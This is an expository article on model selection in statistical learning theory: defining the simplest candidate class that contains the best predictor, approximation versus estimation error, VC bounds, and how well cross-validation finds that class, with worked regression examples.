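# Choosing the simplest model class that contains the best predictor

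## What does it mean for a model class to contain the best predictor?

In statistics and machine learning, model selection means using data to choose a set of predictors in which to look for a good one. A predictor is a function that takes some facts about a case as input and outputs a guess at another fact. Such a set of predictors is called a candidate class, or class, though statisticians mostly say "model". A class that is too small may leave out the best predictor, while one that is too large makes that predictor hard to find from limited data. The least complex class that still contains the best predictor avoids both problems. Defining that class exactly requires some terms from statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008).

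### Loss, risk and overfitting

Suppose a learner wants to predict the sale price of houses from 20 variables, such as floor area, age and distance to the nearest station. The data are N past sales, each with its 20 values and its price. A linear regression predicts the price by multiplying each variable by a coefficient and adding the results to a constant.

The loss measures how wrong a predictor h is on a single case. For prices the usual choice is the squared error, $(h(x)-y)^2$, where x stands for the 20 values and y for the price. For yes-or-no questions the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h, written L(h), is its expected loss on a new case from the same distribution P that produced the data. The learner does not know P and so cannot compute a risk. The average loss on the N training cases is within reach, though, and this is the empirical risk:

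$$L_N(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h(x_i)-y_i)^2$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk in a class. For linear regression with squared error, ERM is ordinary least squares.

The standard theory lets P be any distribution, but it requires P to stay fixed and the cases to be independent draws from it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example of how these assumptions can fail. Tests are expensive and chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

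ERM can go badly wrong even with good data. Suppose the learner has only 21 sales. A regression on all 20 variables has 21 coefficients, counting the constant, and barring coincidences, 21 coefficients can reproduce 21 prices exactly. The empirical risk is then zero, and it would still be zero if someone had shuffled the prices among the houses. This is overfitting, where the empirical risk is low but the risk is much higher. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a more extreme example. Inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 for inputs below one half and +1 for the rest. A classifier that stores the training labels and answers +1 everywhere else makes no training errors, yet it is wrong on half of all new cases, no better than random guessing.

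The gap arises because the same noise in the training data affects both the fit and the score, as Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*. Efron named this gap "optimism" in 1986.

### Listing the classes

One sensible way to divide the regressions on 20 variables into classes is to fix an order for the variables and let class p hold the regressions that use only the first p, with p running from 0 (just a constant) to 20. These 21 classes are nested, meaning each lies inside the next. Training error is useless for choosing among them, because a larger class contains every predictor in a smaller one, so its lowest empirical risk is never higher. A learner who went by training error would almost always choose all 20 variables.

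The learner could also allow any subset of the variables, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, classes. Many pairs of these classes overlap without either class containing the other. For example, the class of regressions on variables 1 and 2 and the class of regressions on variables 2 and 3 share the regressions that use only variable 2.

The union of all the candidate classes is the full space H, everything the learner is willing to consider. Here both lists have the same H, namely all linear regressions on the 20 variables. The best predictor, h\*, is one with the lowest risk in H. The risk of a class M is the lowest risk of any predictor in it:

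$$L(\mathcal M) = \min_{h \in \mathcal M} L(h)$$

So a class contains a best predictor exactly when L(M) = L(h\*).

Here, "best" means best within H. If prices depend on floor area multiplied by the quality of the neighbourhood, and H contains only linear regressions on the separate variables, some predictor outside H does better than h\*. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf measure approximation error, the error due to searching a restricted class, against the best of all possible functions. Marcondes and Peixoto (2023), in *Distribution-Free Deviation Bounds and the Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*, measure the corresponding error against h\*, as L(M) − L(h\*). This error is zero for any class that contains a best predictor in H, however poor that predictor may be in absolute terms.

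As an artificial example, suppose the 20 variables are independent, each with mean zero and variance one, and the price, in suitable units, is a constant plus 3x₁ + 2x₃ + x₇ plus noise of variance 4. The other 17 variables are irrelevant. Leaving out a useful variable then adds the square of its coefficient to the risk, and no regression can have a risk below 4, the variance of the noise.

| Class in the chain | Useful variables left out | Risk of the class |
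|---|---|---|
| constant only | 1, 3, 7 | 18 |
| first 1 or 2 variables | 3, 7 | 9 |
| first 3 to 6 variables | 7 | 5 |
| first 7 to 20 variables | none | 4 |

The risk of the class never increases along a chain, as Arlot and Celisse (2009) note in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*. In this case, it falls in three steps and then stays constant.

### Measuring complexity

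Fourteen of the classes in the table contain the best predictor, and choosing the least complex of them requires a measure of complexity. The classical measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is defined for classes of yes-or-no predictors. A class shatters a set of points if its predictors can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

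Suppose the data are points on a line, and each predictor cuts the line at one place and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, with either side allowed to be "yes". One cut is enough for any of the four possible labellings of two points. Three points have eight labellings, and one of them, yes, no, yes, would need two cuts. The VC dimension is therefore 2. For straight-line cuts in the plane it is 3, and with p variables it is p + 1. The class has to shatter only one set of that size. A straight cut in the plane cannot produce every labelling of three points in a row, but the VC dimension is still 3 because it can produce every labelling of three points at the corners of a triangle.

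A regression returns numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so defining the VC dimension of a class of regressions takes an extra step. Marcondes and Peixoto take a predictor and a threshold and mark each possible case "yes" if the predictor's loss reaches the threshold and "no" otherwise. The VC dimension of the class is the VC dimension of the set of all yes-or-no functions obtained this way. For linear regressions, it increases with each added variable and is the same for any two classes with the same number of variables, so in the house-price example, ordering the classes by number of variables gives the same result as ordering them by VC dimension.

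The VC dimension does not depend on P. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this both a strength and a weakness, because bounds that use it hold for every distribution but are often loose as a result. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the data at hand, does depend on P and usually gives sharper bounds. Marcondes and Peixoto use the VC dimension, but they point out that their results for bounded losses also apply to other complexity measures with the same kind of bounds.

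### The target class

Marcondes and Peixoto define the target class M\* in two steps. First keep the candidate classes whose risk is lowest. Then, among those, take the one with the lowest VC dimension:

$$\mathcal L^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal M} L(\mathcal M), \qquad \mathcal M^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal M \in \mathcal L^*} d_{VC}(\mathcal M)$$

In the chain, the first step keeps the 14 classes with seven or more variables, and the second picks the class of the first seven. In the list of all subsets, the first step keeps the 131,072 subsets that include variables 1, 3 and 7, and the second picks {1, 3, 7}. The best predictor is the same function in both cases. The chain's target includes four useless variables because no class in the chain contains variables 1, 3 and 7 without them.

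Under this definition, risk takes strict priority over complexity, so a simpler class is never preferred if its lowest risk is even slightly higher. If variable 20 is given a true coefficient of 0.01, the lowest attainable risk is still 4, but every class without that variable now has a risk of at least 4.0001. In the chain, this moves M\* from seven variables to twenty. Because the definition has no tolerance, a procedure can "miss" the target class even when the class it selects has almost the same lowest risk.

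The idea predates this paper. *Learning the Hypotheses Space from data Part II* (2020) and *Learning the hypotheses space from data through a U-curve algorithm* (2021) both target the class of least VC dimension that contains a best predictor. A related, older concept in statistics is the "true model", which Arlot and Celisse define as the smallest candidate class that contains the target function, the best of all functions and not just the best in H. They say that in many settings no true model exists. The requirement for M\* is much weaker, because some predictor in H must be the best in H even when all of them are bad.

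Arlot and Celisse also distinguish the goal of finding a predictor with low risk ("estimation") from the goal of recovering the true model ("identification"). The same distinction applies to M\*. In the example, a learner who picks the first 12 variables has chosen a class with a risk of 4, the same as M\*, but has not found M\*. Choosing a class larger than M\* with the same risk is called over-selection.

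**Ties.** Suppose variable 7 is floor area in square metres and variable 8 is the same area in square feet. The subsets {1, 3, 7} and {1, 3, 8} then have equal risk and equal VC dimension. Marcondes and Peixoto count such classes as one because their theory distinguishes classes only by risk and complexity. M\* is therefore a group of interchangeable classes, though it often has only one member. Ties are harmless for prediction, but they can be a problem for someone who wants to know which variables matter, because two quite different sets of variables can also tie.

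M\* depends on P, because the risks do. If variable 7 is the size of the garden, and gardens have no effect on prices in another city, the chain's target there is the class with the first three variables. M\* also depends on the list of classes. If the learner had put the three useful variables first, the chain's target would have had three variables. If the list had held only the classes with 5, 10 and 20 variables, the target would have had ten. Because M\* depends on P, nobody can name it before seeing data, so a selection procedure has to estimate it.

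In some problems, no class contains a best predictor because every enlargement lowers the risk. For example, polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on without end fit an exponential curve more and more closely, but none fits it exactly. Marcondes and Peixoto rule this out by assuming a finite list in which every class attains its lowest risk. M\* then always exists, but it may be the whole of H, in which case knowing it doesn't narrow the choice of class. Their simulations use up to 1,000 variables and four true relations. Two of the relations involve only the first tenth of the variables, and M\* among variable subsets is the class of regressions on that tenth. In the other two, every variable has an effect, and M\* is H.

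### Estimating the risk of a class

The learner cannot compute L(M), so it needs a substitute for the first step of the definition. The oldest is to score a fitted predictor on data not used to fit it. Lei traces this to Larson, who pointed out in 1931 that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those it came from.

In the hold-out method, the learner splits the data once, for example by putting 150 of 200 sales in a training sample and the other 50 in a validation sample. For each class, the learner runs ERM on the training sample and averages the resulting predictor's loss over the validation sample. It then chooses the class with the lowest average loss. One weakness is that the ranking depends on which 50 sales are in the validation sample.

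Averaging over every possible split instead would mean considering more than 10⁴² ways of choosing 40 sales out of 200. Geisser introduced k-fold cross-validation in the mid-1970s to avoid that computation, according to *Optimal cross-validation in density estimation with the $L^2$-loss* (2008). With k = 5, the method works as follows.

1. Divide the 200 sales into five folds of 40.
2. Set the first fold aside, and for each class run ERM on the other 160 sales.
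3. Average the loss of each fitted predictor over the 40 sales set aside.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds in turn, so that every sale serves for validation exactly once.
5. For each class, average the five results, and choose the class with the lowest average.

In symbols, with N = kn cases in k folds $F_1, \dots, F_k$ of size n, and with $\hat h^{(j)}_{\mathcal M}$ for the predictor that ERM returns from class M when fold j is left out, the cross-validated risk of the class is

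$$\hat L(\mathcal M) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in F_j} \ell\big(\hat h^{(j)}_{\mathcal M}, (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss. Setting k = N gives leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case. For the chain of 21 classes, five folds mean 105 regressions, which a laptop finishes at once. For all subsets they mean over five million. If two classes tie for the lowest cross-validated risk, Marcondes and Peixoto take the one with the lower VC dimension, copying the two steps that define M\* with estimated risks in place of true ones.

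Even on average, the cross-validated risk of a class does not exactly equal the risk of its best predictor. A validation fold gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of the fitted predictor, which is generally worse than the best one in its class because it was fitted to 160 sales, without full knowledge of P. This difference in risk, called the estimation error, tends to grow with the complexity of the class. In the example, the best predictor has a risk of exactly 4 in both the class of the first seven variables and the class of all 20, but the cross-validated risks of both classes will tend to be above 4, and the larger class's will tend to be higher.

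## Why aim for the simplest such class, and what does a wrong choice cost?

A learner who searches a class M and returns the fitted predictor $\hat h_{\mathcal M}$ usually ends up with a higher risk than h\*. Adding and subtracting the risk of the class splits this excess risk into estimation error and approximation error:

$$L(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) - L(h^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) - L(\mathcal M)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(\mathcal M) - L(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

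In the house-price example, the best predictor in the class of the first three variables has a risk of 5, and h\* has a risk of 4. If least squares in that class returns a predictor with a risk of 5.2, the excess risk is 1.2, of which 1 is approximation error and 0.2 is estimation error. Data on more sales would tend to reduce the estimation error but would not change the approximation error, which depends only on P and the class.

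*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) attributes the larger estimation error of larger classes to multiple hypothesis testing, because a small sample cannot reliably separate many candidates. It also describes a third component, optimisation error, which arises when the learner's algorithm fails to reach the lowest empirical risk in the class. Least squares has an exact solution, so this component is zero in the examples here.

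Marcondes and Peixoto define four errors, numbered I to IV, for the class $\hat{\mathcal M}$ that the learner selected from data.

| Type | Definition | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| I | $\sup_{h \in \hat{\mathcal M}} \lvert L_N(h) - L(h) \rvert$ | largest gap between empirical risk and risk in the class |
| II | $L(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) - L(\hat{\mathcal M})$ | estimation error |
| III | $L(\hat{\mathcal M}) - L(h^*)$ | approximation error |
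| IV | $L(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) - L(h^*)$ | excess risk |

So type IV is the sum of types II and III. The type III error is constant for a class fixed in advance, but here it is random too, because another sample might have led to another class. Type I is not part of the sum, but the usual way to bound type II is through it.

### How large can the estimation error be?

Suppose the empirical risk of every predictor in M is within t of its risk. The best predictor in M then has an empirical risk of at most L(M) + t. ERM returns a predictor whose empirical risk is no higher than that, and whose risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most t. Its risk is therefore at most L(M) + 2t, so the type II error is at most twice the type I error.

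It remains to find a t that works for all predictors at once. For a single predictor chosen before seeing the data, the average loss over N cases is typically within about 1/√N of the risk. For a finite class of K predictors and losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound, which Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, takes from a textbook, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

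The number of predictors affects t only through its logarithm. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, increasing the number of predictors from a thousand to a million raises t from 0.073 to 0.094.

Most useful classes are infinite, so ln K is no help. VC theory replaces it with a term that depends on the VC dimension d of the class. For a loss between 0 and C, the version in Marcondes and Peixoto is

$$P\big(L(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) - L(\mathcal M) > \varepsilon\big) \le 8\exp\left\{ d\left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{d}\right) - \frac{N\varepsilon^2}{128\,C^2}\right\}$$

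The bound assumes independent cases from a fixed distribution P and a bounded loss, but nothing else about P. For yes-or-no predictors with d = 5, it guarantees an estimation error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability only at about 900,000 cases, and for d = 20 only at about 3.4 million. This makes it unsuitable for planning sample sizes, but it is useful for showing how the error scales. The estimation error is at most of order √(d ln(N/d)/N), so the data requirement grows roughly in proportion to d.

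A sharper analysis removes the logarithm. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) reviews the known rates for yes-or-no predictors with 0–1 loss. In the general case, ERM has estimation error of order √(d/N), ignoring the confidence term, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case.

A simple example makes the lower bound plausible. The class of all labellings of d equally likely inputs has VC dimension d. At each input, the label is "yes" with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, where γ is small. Among N training examples, each input appears about N/d times, which is enough to detect a bias of about √(d/N) but not one much smaller. If γ is just under that threshold, the learner picks the less likely label at a fair share of the inputs. Each such mistake raises the probability of error at that input by 2γ,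 so the learner's overall error rate exceeds the best possible by an amount of order √(d/N).

When some predictor in the class makes no errors, learning is much faster. The rates also depend on whether the learner must return a member of the class, as ERM does, or may return another function, such as a majority vote among members. In the table, τ is the risk of the best predictor in the class, and the entries omit constants and confidence terms.

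| Best risk in the class | ERM | Best rate for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| zero | d ln(N/d)/N | d/N |
| well above zero | √(d/N) | √(d/N) |
| small, equal to τ | √(τ d ln(1/τ)/N) + d ln(N/d)/N | √(τ d/N) + d/N |

Hanneke and colleagues proved that the extra factor √ln(1/τ) is unavoidable, over most of the range of small τ, for any learner that must choose its predictor from the class. They also built a learner that avoids the factor by going outside the class. It looks for pairs of near-optimal predictors that often disagree, then fits one predictor for the cases where the two members of every pair agree and another for the rest. This learner fell short of the best rate when τ was very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) closed that gap, so the right-hand column is now attainable for every τ. Because the constant in the theorem is 200 million,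 the result establishes how the error scales but gives little information about its size at realistic sample sizes.

The upper bounds hold for every distribution P. The lower bounds show only that, for every learner, there is some class of VC dimension d and some P on which it does this badly. On an easier distribution, the estimation error can be far smaller, and a class with a lower VC dimension then has a better guarantee but not necessarily a lower estimation error.

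None of this strictly applies to linear regression, because squared error has no upper limit. Marcondes and Peixoto handle unbounded losses by bounding errors relative to the risk and requiring that very large losses be rare enough. Even then, they have to cap the regression coefficients at a very large constant for the conditions to hold. For one kind of regression problem, we can instead calculate the expected excess risk exactly, which is much better.

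### Twenty variables, five of which matter

Suppose the 20 inputs are independent standard Gaussians and

$$y = 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) + 0.1\,x_5 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The other fifteen variables have coefficients of zero. Class p holds the regressions on the first p variables, without a constant, for p from 0 to 20. The risk of h\* is 1, the noise variance. The first class that contains it has five variables, so M\* is p = 5.

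Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected risk of least squares in this setting, and credit the case with fewer variables than data to Breiman and Freedman (1983). Write B for the sum of the squared coefficients of the omitted variables and n for the number of training cases. Subtracting the noise variance from their formula leaves the expected excess risk:

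$$B + (1+B)\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \qquad (p \le n-2)$$

The first term is the approximation error, calculated as in the house-price example.

The second term is the expected estimation error. The omitted variables are independent of the ones in the regression, so they act as extra noise and bring the total noise variance to 1 + B. The least-squares estimate of each of the p coefficients then has an expected squared error of (1 + B)/(n − p − 1). Because the inputs have variance one, the expected estimation error is the sum of these squared errors, p(1 + B)/(n − p − 1).

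The estimation error therefore falls roughly as p/n, much faster than the worst-case √(d/N) for classification, even though the noise never goes away. This is because the loss grows with the square of a coefficient's error, so a coefficient that is off by 1/√n adds only 1/n to the loss.

| Variables p | Approximation error | Estimation error, n = 50 | Total, n = 50 | Estimation error, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 1,000 |
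|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.0643 | 0.5743 | 0.0030 | 0.5130 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0898 | **0.0998** | 0.0041 | 0.0141 |
| 5 (M\*) | 0 | 0.1136 | 0.1136 | 0.0050 | **0.0050** |
| 20 | 0 | 0.6897 | 0.6897 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |

With 1,000 cases, M\* predicts clearly better than the alternatives. With only 50, the class of the first four variables predicts better than M\*, even though it doesn't contain the best predictor, because estimating the fifth coefficient adds about 0.024 to the estimation error and removes only 0.01 of approximation error.

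More data greatly reduces the excess risk from using too many variables, but barely reduces the excess risk from using too few. Stopping at two variables adds 0.51 to the excess risk however much data the learner collects, so going from 50 cases to 1,000 improves the total by only about a tenth. Using all 20 variables is the worst choice in the table at n = 50, worse even than using two, but by n = 1,000 its excess risk is down to 0.02. That is still about four times the excess risk of M\*, because it estimates four times as many coefficients, but both are small.

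At the other extreme, over-selection can be a disaster. With 22 cases the expected excess risk of the 20-variable regression is 20, about twenty times the cost of ignoring the inputs altogether and always predicting zero. With 21 cases it is infinite. (What happens when there are more variables than cases is a separate matter, taken up in "Does the trade-off hold for models with more parameters than data?".)

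### When the target class becomes the best choice

Setting the excess risks for p = 4 and p = 5 equal gives n = 106, where both are exactly 0.05. Below that the smaller class does better on average, and above it M\* does. More generally, if a class of p variables lacks only one useful variable, with coefficient b, and the noise variance is σ², adding that variable starts to pay at

$$n = p + 2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

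Here that is 4 + 2 + 1/0.01, or 106. If the fifth coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would be 10,006. The denominator b² is the risk gap ε\*, the difference in risk between M\* and the best class without h\*.

The formula matches the familiar rule of thumb that a variable is worth including once its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate. This is less strict than requiring statistical significance. At n = 106 the fifth coefficient is about one standard error from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it only about one time in six. So as the sample grows, M\* becomes the best class well before a learner could confidently tell that the fifth variable matters.

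Of all the classes in the chain, the one with no variables is best on average with nine cases or fewer. The class of the first four variables is best from 10 to 105 cases, and M\* is best from 107 onwards. The class of all 20 variables is never best. Although it contains h\* and the four-variable class does not, it takes 1,621 cases to do as well as the four-variable class.

In the house-price example, giving variable 20 a coefficient of 0.01 moved the chain's target class from seven variables to twenty. If the inputs are Gaussian, then by the same calculation the twenty-variable class predicts better than the seven-variable one only above about 520,000 sales. A learner with a few thousand sales does better to choose seven variables, even though this misses M\*.

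In this kind of problem, M\* eventually has the lowest total error of any class. A class without h\* has an approximation error above zero that no amount of data removes, while the estimation error of M\* goes to zero. With a finite list of classes, there is therefore a sample size beyond which M\* has a lower total error than every class without h\*. Larger classes that contain h\* have no approximation error either, but they have more coefficients to estimate, so their total error is higher than that of M\* at every sample size. However, the sample size at which M\* becomes the best class depends on the unknown coefficients. Aiming for M\* makes sense when the data are plentiful relative to the risk gap. For a learner with fewer data who only wants good predictions, the right aim is the class with the lowest total error at the sample size at hand, which may be smaller than M\*.

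### Does this favour simple theories?

This example doesn't support Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, if "prefer" means "believe". At n = 50 the four-variable class predicts best, but the corresponding theory is false because variable 5 does have an effect.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) makes the same point with two variables. A regression that wrongly omits the second variable has more bias, but its variance can be so much smaller that it predicts better than the correctly specified regression. This happens, for example, when the omitted coefficient is small. In the formula above, a large noise variance also favors the smaller regression. The paper cites a more general inequality, by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), for omitting any number of predictors.

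*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument* (Sterkenburg, 2023) sets out a narrower argument about means and ends that learning theory does support. A learner who wants low risk has reason to search a simpler class because ERM has better guarantees there. But the guarantee is only that the fitted predictor will do nearly as well as the best one in M, so if the best one is terrible, the fitted one will be too. Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge has to limit the push towards simplicity. A 2026 sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, extends the argument to procedures that accept a somewhat worse fit in return for a simpler predictor, and neither argument requires the world to be simple.

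Shuffling the variables shows the role of prior knowledge. In the example, the learner listed the five useful ones first, in order of importance. Suppose instead that the order is random. Belkin and colleagues also give the expected risk for a random choice of p variables. With the coefficients above and n = 50, their formula gives an expected excess risk of 0.96 for five variables and 0.69 for all twenty. At this sample size every added variable helps on average, so the largest class in the chain is now the best one to choose in advance. M\* is no longer small either, because the last of the five useful variables is, on average, between positions 17 and 18. Small classes did well in the original chain because the learner's ordering put good predictors in them, which their small size alone did not guarantee.

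### Bias and variance

Many texts describe this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf write that statisticians call the estimation error "variance" and the approximation error "bias", and Marcondes and Peixoto use the words loosely in the same way. Neal finds the approximation-estimation and bias-variance trade-offs similar in character but not identical, and Brown and Ali worked out exactly how they differ.

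If we train on many independent samples of the same size and average the resulting predictions at every input x, we get an average predictor $\bar h$. With squared error, the bias is the mean squared difference between $\bar h$ and the Bayes predictor, which is the best of all functions. The variance is the mean squared difference between $\bar h$ and the predictor fitted to any one sample. The approximation error depends instead on the best predictor in the class, whether or not training comes near it, so unlike the bias it doesn't depend on the sample size or the training algorithm.

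For ERM with squared error, Brown and Ali's result is

$$\text{bias} = \text{approximation error} + \underbrace{L(\bar h) - L(\mathcal M)}_{\text{estimation bias}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb E\,L(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) - L(\bar h)$$

They measure approximation error from the Bayes predictor rather than h\*, which makes no difference in the 20-variable example because the true relation is a linear regression. The expected estimation error is the sum of the estimation bias and the variance, so part of it counts as bias. If the algorithm doesn't reach the lowest empirical risk, the optimisation error is included in the variance. The result covers a broader family of losses than squared error, but not the 0–1 loss, for which no decomposition of this form exists. The split into approximation and estimation error works for any loss.

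The distinction makes no numerical difference in the 20-variable example. Least-squares coefficient estimates are correct on average, so $\bar h$ is the best predictor in the class, the estimation bias is zero, and the two columns of errors in the table are also the bias and the variance. Brown and Ali state this equivalence for least squares in general. It is exact when the expected output is linear in the variables used, as it is here. If the true relation is curved, the average of the fitted lines can differ slightly from the best line in small samples.

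For other classes the difference can be large, and an average of predictors can fit better than any single predictor in the class. A regression stump predicts one number below a threshold and another above it. Brown and Ali draw two stumps, one stepping from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6 and the other from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. Their average has two steps, with values 6.55, 8 and 9.4, so it is not a stump. In their example it fits the data better than any single stump. The estimation bias is then negative and can cancel the approximation error. With squared error, this cannot happen if every average of predictors in the class is also in the class, as it is for linear regressions.

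*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) makes a similar split and argues that estimation bias deserves more attention in deep learning. Existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right predictor, leave out both this bias and the approximation error.

Because of this cancellation, bias is a poor guide to whether a class contains the best predictor. Brown and Ali fitted regression trees of increasing depth to synthetic data. The bias fell to zero once the depth passed 6, but the approximation error stayed above zero. Even if a learner could measure bias exactly, picking the simplest class with zero bias would have led to a class that lacks the best predictor.

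## How close does cross-validation come with a realistic amount of data?

For a class of VC dimension 5, guaranteeing an estimation error of at most 0.1 with the VC bound takes about 900,000 cases. Choosing among already fitted predictors takes far fewer. Suppose the learner splits the data once, fits one predictor in each of K classes on the training sample, and scores all K predictors on n validation cases. Statisticians compare the best-scoring predictor with the choice of an "oracle", an imaginary chooser who knows the true risks and picks the fitted predictor with the lowest risk. An oracle inequality bounds the best-scoring predictor's risk by the risk of the oracle's choice, sometimes multiplied by a constant above 1, plus a remainder that shrinks as the data grow.

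This does not depend on the risk gap ε\*. When two fitted predictors have nearly equal risks, the learner may well pick the worse one, but its risk is only slightly higher.

### Ten candidates and 1,200 cases

Take a loss between 0 and 1 and one fixed predictor. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average loss over n independent cases differs from its risk by more than t with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The K predictors depend only on the training sample, so they count as fixed when the learner turns to the validation cases. The probability that at least one of the K averages is off by more than t is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

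$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound for ERM in a finite class has the same form, with training cases in place of validation cases. As there, the learner loses at most 2t, here compared with the oracle. To lose at most 0.1 with 95% confidence among ten predictors, set t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln 400}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

The number of validation cases needed again grows with the logarithm of K, so a thousand candidates need only about 2,120 cases, and 1,048,576 candidates, one for every subset of 20 variables, need about 3,510. A tighter limit on the loss requires far more data. Losing at most 0.01 among ten candidates takes about 120,000 cases.

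The guarantee covers only the choice among the predictors, so if all ten are wrong 40% of the time, the chosen one is too. It also covers only a single split into training and validation data. With k folds, the argument works for each fold separately but not for the averaged scores, because every validation case is also used to fit the predictors for the other folds.

### When the remainder shrinks faster

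Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, proved an inequality that does allow several folds. The candidates can be fitted predictors of any kind. The splits must not depend on the data, and the validation part must be at least a fixed fraction of the sample, which excludes leave-one-out. Write R for the excess risk measured from the best of all functions, $\hat h$ for the winner and $h^\circ$ for the oracle's choice, both fitted on the training parts. For any a > 0, the theorem has the form

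$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat h) \le (1+2a)\,\mathbb E\,R(h^\circ) + C_a\,\frac{\log(1+K)}{n^{1/p}}$$

where p lies between 1 and 2. For a bounded loss, p = 2 always works, even with a = 0, and the remainder is then of order log K/√n. With p = 1 it is of order log K/n. This requires a > 0 and a condition on the noise: when we compare a predictor's loss with that of the best function, the variance of the difference must be at most a constant times the predictor's excess risk.

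Squared error shows why the condition helps. Suppose a predictor differs from the true regression function by d(x), and the noise e has variance σ². On a single case, the predictor's loss exceeds that of the true function by d(x)² − 2e·d(x). The mean of this difference is the excess risk r, and for small r its variance is about 4σ²r. The average over n cases therefore has a standard error of about 2σ√(r/n), which shrinks with r. As a result, r is hard to detect only if it is not much larger than 4σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, 4σ²/n is 0.004, whereas 1/√n is 0.032.

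Yes-or-no predictors don't always get this benefit. Two of them can disagree on many cases and still have nearly equal risks if the labels in those cases are close to coin flips. The variance of the loss difference then stays large while the difference in risk shrinks. If the probability of a "yes" is at least a fixed distance from one half at every input, the remainder is again of order log K/n. Van der Vaart and colleagues also give rates for intermediate cases.

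In the 20-variable example with 1,000 cases, M\* has an expected excess risk of 0.005, so a remainder of about 0.03 would make the inequality nearly useless. Even log K/n is of the same order as that excess risk or somewhat larger. So when one of the classes contains the true function, the theorem doesn't show that the ratio of the winner's excess risk to the oracle's approaches 1. The constants are also large. For squared error with bounded predictors and thin-tailed noise, 21 candidates and 200 validation cases give a remainder well above 1. Like the VC bounds, the theorem is more useful for understanding how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

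### A benchmark that depends on the sample size

M\* depends only on P and the list of classes, while the oracle's choice also depends on the data because it compares fitted predictors. With 50 cases in the 20-variable example, the four-variable class predicts better on average than M\*, so choosing it counts as a success under an oracle inequality even though it doesn't contain h\*. By 1,000 cases, the oracle's choice and M\* largely coincide.

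Another difference is that van der Vaart and colleagues compare the winner with an oracle that chooses among predictors fitted only to the training part, whereas in practice the learner usually refits the chosen class on all the data. Refitting normally helps, but the best class for 40 cases may not be the best for 50.

### How many folds?

With k folds, each fit uses (k − 1)/k of the data. The formula of Belkin and colleagues gives the effect of this reduction on the scores in the 20-variable example. The table shows the expected cross-validated risk minus the noise variance for a sample of 50.

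| Folds | Cases per fit | 2 variables | 4 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 50 (leave-one-out) | 49 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| refit on all data | 50 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Cross-validation with few folds makes every class look worse than it will be after refitting, especially large classes, so it favours small ones. For example, the four-variable class and M\* perform equally well on average when fitted to 106 cases. With a sample of 120, M\* is the better class to refit, but five-fold cross-validation fits on only 96 cases and therefore favours the four-variable class on average. The error is harmless here because it adds about 0.001 to the risk, but the bias can be serious with two folds and a large class.

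Arlot and Lerasle (2016), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, worked out both the bias and the variance in a setting where exact formulas are available. The learner sees n draws of a random quantity and estimates its probability density, for instance with a histogram. Each class fixes the bins, and the loss corresponds to the integrated squared difference between the estimated and the true density. (They write V for the number of folds.)

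In that setting, k-fold cross-validation overstates the expected estimation error of every class by exactly the fraction 1/(k − 1), because the error is inversely proportional to the number of cases and each fit uses only (k − 1)/k of them. Arlot and Lerasle then proved an oracle inequality against an oracle that uses all n cases, a harder benchmark than the one van der Vaart and colleagues used. Its leading factor is about 1 + 1/(k − 1), or 1.25 for five folds. They conjecture that the factor cannot fall to 1 with a fixed number of folds, which Arlot had already proved for one kind of regression.

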